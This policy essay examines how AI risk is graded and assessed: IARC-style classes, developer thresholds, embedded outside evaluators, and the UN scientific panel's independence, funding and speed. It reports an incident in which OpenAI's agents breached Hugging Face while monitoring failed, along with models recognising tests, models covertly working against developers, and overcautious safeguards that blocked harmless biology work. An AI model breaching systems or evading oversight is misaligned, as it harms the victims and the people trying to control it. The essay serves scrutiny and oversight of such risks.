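Critics of IARC argue that its classes mislead people about how large a danger is. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1, some newspapers reported that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. In 2016, a group of toxicologists led by Alan Boobis objected that the scheme puts processed meat in the same class as mustard gas, and argued for replacing it with one that accounts for potency.

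The confusion can also undermine the actions a grade triggers. California law ties the state's list of carcinogens to IARC's classifications, so the state added glyphosate in 2017. Producers sued over the cancer warnings the listing would have required, and federal courts blocked the requirement, partly because most regulators had not found that glyphosate causes cancer.

The best reply is to print an estimate of the size of the risk next to the grade, as the World Health Organization did when it compared deaths from processed meat and tobacco. Such an estimate may not exist for AI, but an assessment body can at least report the level of risk separately from the strength of the evidence for it. A minister would learn more from "Critical, demonstrated by working attacks" or "Critical, not ruled out" than from "Critical" alone.

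Anthropic has partly moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier system card, reports that the version of the company's scaling policy adopted in February 2026 puts more emphasis on overall assessments of risk. This may give a fuller picture, but people again have to consider how large the risk is, a question thresholds were meant to let them set aside.

### Whether anything could be released

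Another worry is that nobody can completely rule out a danger, so the rule would block every model. IARC's record gives this some support. It once had a class for agents that are probably not carcinogenic, but it put only one substance there, a chemical used to make nylon, and dropped the class in 2019.

When developers have been unable to rule out a danger, they have more often added safeguards and restricted access than withheld the model. OpenAI planned to release Astra while limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers. OpenAI rated both models Critical. A ban on GPT-6 Cyber would have prevented some useful work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious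 flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla began to fix.

The safeguards can also block too much harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% for this reason, while keeping the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology. The earlier rule was evidently too cautious, but the company could correct it within months.

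The opposite worry seems at least as serious. If the developer decides both that a model is dangerous and that its own safeguards are good enough, the rule may barely constrain the developer. OpenAI announced in the same statement that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

### Comparing levels across developers

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are fairly similar for biological and chemical weapons, since both concern known threats and people with basic training. The higher levels are harder to match. A model that helped an expert develop a new weapon could meet OpenAI's definition of Critical but not reach CB-2, because it had not replaced the expert. Google DeepMind (2025) has its own Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

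A company can also change its own levels. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic used to define CB-2 by whether a model could help moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now defines it by whether a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company rewords a threshold that its models are approaching.

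OpenAI's response to a level isn't fixed either. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to reduce its own safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. This stops one careless company from making everyone else's precautions pointless, but two models at the same level could then have quite different safeguards.

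An assessment body could deal with much of this by defining a few reference levels, such as "enables a novice to make a known biological weapon", and grading the evidence on each developer's models against them. Developers would not need to adopt the same framework. But the body would need to see their test results and know whether a low grade meant that the developer had tested thoroughly and found nothing or had barely tested.

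## Access to evidence, independence and speed

Suppose a developer runs ten trials of whether its model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, and publishes only the seven that found no effect. An assessment body could agree on a measure of uplift, weight its experts by their track records and publish every dissent, but still underestimate the danger because it never saw the other three trials. It would also struggle if it saw all ten but could not check how the developer ran them, or if the results arrived after the developer had replaced the model.

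### What outsiders can see inside the companies

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand evidence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, test models itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, so the UN panel might learn that the Commission had fined a company but not see the tests behind the decision.

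Outside the EU, access depends mostly on what developers agree to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why examining a finished model just before release is not enough. A company may use the model internally long before then, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than outsiders have usually tested models.

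On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so outsiders should examine the material and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

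OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
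| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; can publicly explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments | Focuses on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
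| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention that promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it gives access "based on what each evaluation needs". This access can still include unreleased models, source code and training data, but an evaluator given a fixed list of material may not know what the list leaves out.

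The new access also covers some risks better than others. OpenAI's four partners will mostly study whether its models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None is tasked with measuring how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio's work at Anthropic comes closest, but SecureBio has the most restrictive of the three levels of access Anthropic is developing. An assessment body may therefore soon have better evidence on loss of control while still depending on developers for evidence on biological misuse.

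Even when reviewers are allowed to publish a conclusion, readers may not be able to check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. If reviewers can contest a redaction in public, readers at least learn that an independent expert considered the hidden material important.

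Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI's November agreements provide for discussions with its researchers and engineers, which may help if staff trust that they can speak frankly.

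The companies still choose their evaluators, and nobody has settled who should pay them in the long run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### From the evaluator to the assessment body

Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report can compel a developer to hand anything over. Their writers can use what evaluators publish, but an evaluator usually studies one company and chooses its own questions, so its findings may not help a panel compare several companies.

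There have been two attempts to make more evidence available. At a meeting that France organised on 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text that would put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The directory could save an assessment body a lot of searching, but the most important results on weapons are also the most likely to count as sensitive. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

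An assessment body could ask embedded evaluators a short list of standard questions, such as whether a developer had run any undisclosed tests of biological uplift. The answers would reveal little that could help an attacker. Alternatively, a few members of the body could examine confidential files and report to the rest. Sceptics would then be unable to read the evidence behind the verdict, a problem EFSA also had with glyphosate.

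### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Six months later, the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing its members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

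The American representative called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel can't regulate or prescribe policy, but its reports inform the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern AI, so the American worry about the UN's role has some basis. More transparency about the panel's members would not remove that objection. The objection also matters for access to evidence, because most leading developers are American and their government has little reason to press them to help a panel it voted against.

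Ukraine abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list as a whole. This made it harder for governments to bargain over individuals, but it also meant that Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding support from the other 39.

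### Political legitimacy and scientific credibility

Governments had already argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. In the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide it, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Oweke considers it essential to balance political relevance with freedom from political influence, and each side stressed one of the two.

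Governments are less involved in the UN panel than in the IPCC. All the IPCC's member governments meet to decide its rules on conflicts of interest, reviews and approval. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel, so the resolution that created it did not specify how the panel should set its rules. Its members therefore avoid line-by-line negotiation, but no government has formally accepted their procedures.

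After the vote, the UK's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for much the same in July.

### Money, members and developers' figures

The resolution asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources". According to a United Nations transcript, a journalist pointed out to Guterres that the organisation was warning it would run out of money in July. He replied that there would be many ways to fund something of global interest. By the time of the July report, the panel had support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with wealth from technology.

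Tucker and colleagues found no published amounts or conditions for this support. They stress that this is not evidence that donors influenced the report. They would prefer contributions to go into a common pool, so that nobody could connect one government's money to a particular piece of work.

They also want a clearer separation between the panel and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate on digital technology. According to Oweke, governments had wanted to avoid relying on that office. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) says the office coordinates the secretariat, which also includes staff from two other UN agencies. It says that, among other safeguards, the secretariat does not direct the members' scientific work and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

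Four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Under a rule of broad consensus, even four members might persuade the others to soften a sentence about their employers. They may also correct mistakes that nobody else would notice. Individual declarations of interests would help readers judge this influence, but Tucker and colleagues found none in July.

The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them confidentially. In its call for members of the EU's scientific panel on AI, the European Commission (2025) promised to publish the declarations of everyone it selected. The UN panel could easily do the same, although publishing them would have limited value without a rule for when members must step aside.

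Experts can also have non-financial interests. Tucker and colleagues say that the July report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but without an account of how the panel chose its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or who was on the panel. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, discloses that she served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

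Tucker and colleagues' last complaint is that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that developers largely assess their own systems, yet relied on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. The complaint is fair for scores that only a developer has checked, but less fair for the doubling time. METR designed that measure and runs the tests itself, although it needs developers' cooperation for some of its work. The panel could address much of the criticism by marking who produced each figure, as the Safety Report does with asterisks.

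### How quickly a report goes out of date

If a capability doubles every d months, evidence that is t months old describes this share of the present level:

share = 2^(−t/d)

With a doubling time of four months, evidence from eight months ago describes 2^(−2), or a quarter of what AI can do now.

The evidence in the 2026 Safety Report was about two months old when the report came out that February. It would be eight months old by August and 14 months old when a successor appeared the following February.

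| Age of the evidence | Share of present level, doubling every 4 months | Share of present level, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 82% |
| 8 months | 25% | 45% |
| 14 months | 9% | 25% |

Publishing more often helps more than writing faster. Even if a yearly report came out the day its evidence closed, the level it described would be only an eighth of the current level by the end of its year, at the faster growth rate.

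The arithmetic applies to a measure such as the time horizon, and an AI system that can handle tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous. Some findings also go out of date slowly, such as those about the legal obstacles to a realistic study of weapons development. When a quantity changes quickly, a body can publish its level with the date of measurement and the rate of change. A reader who knows that AI could handle a two-hour task in December, and that the length doubles every four months, can work out that it should reach eight hours by August. This works well only over short periods, because if the true doubling time is seven months, the August figure is about four and a half hours.

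Many assessments are much slower. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three. Stanford University's AI100 project reports on AI every five years. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the project's third report, which came out on 10 November 2026 and included employment data up to June. Those data were fairly recent, but on the same schedule the next edition will not appear until 2031.

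A year before the UN panel began work, the University of Oxford white paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed half-yearly and ad hoc reports alongside the annual one. The Safety Report's two updates in late 2025 served a similar purpose. Updates take less time to write because they focus on what has changed, but readers have to work out which parts of the main report still stand. Short briefs are faster still, but Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

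### The brief of September 2026

The UN panel first used this faster format for the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before anyone had publicly identified the source. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
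| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the intrusion | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, alongside reviews by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit | 41 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 67 |

The panel therefore took only 26 days after the fuller account. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would have grown by a little under half in the 67 days after the first disclosure. If the panel had waited for its next annual report, due by May 2027, the time horizon would have grown more than fivefold.

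The brief's main conclusion is that the incident was a real example of misalignment, in which a capable system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what people intended. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of how misalignment differs from an ordinary mistake. Making a system more competent can often reduce mistakes, but it also makes a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong goal. The brief also found that several layers of protection, including monitoring and response, had failed at once.

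*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page introducing the brief, calls the case a warning about "one possible route" to loss of control. The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It discussed the incident separately from future agents and gave no probability or date for a severe case, so members with very different forecasts could support the same account. But without probabilities, governments could not tell how far those forecasts differed.

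The panel based the brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. Using both companies' accounts was a useful check, since the victim of a breach has little reason to play it down. METR's investigation, the independent part of the evidence, was more limited than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR had agreed to a brief review of particular questions and had said explicitly that this was not a full investigation of the causes. The panel could explain what the published evidence implied, but it could not find out what OpenAI and METR had left unexamined.

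The brief came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, which gave it an audience that a more polished brief in November would have missed. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres endorsed it the same day and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. Also that day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction.

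The panel worked quickly, which left less time for checking. It labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", and the press release repeats almost the same sentence within one quotation. The repetition is harmless, but outside reviewers might also have questioned the release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel had good evidence that safeguards failed badly at one company, but the claim covers a whole industry, and the release gives no level of confidence for it. UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) opened with the word "unravelling", so many readers probably saw the panel's boldest claim before its caveats.

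The panel promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available, which would let readers see what it had corrected. At the end of September, the original was still the current version. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute how the state counted the incidents. A revised version could assess them, because they are directly relevant to the brief's point that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.
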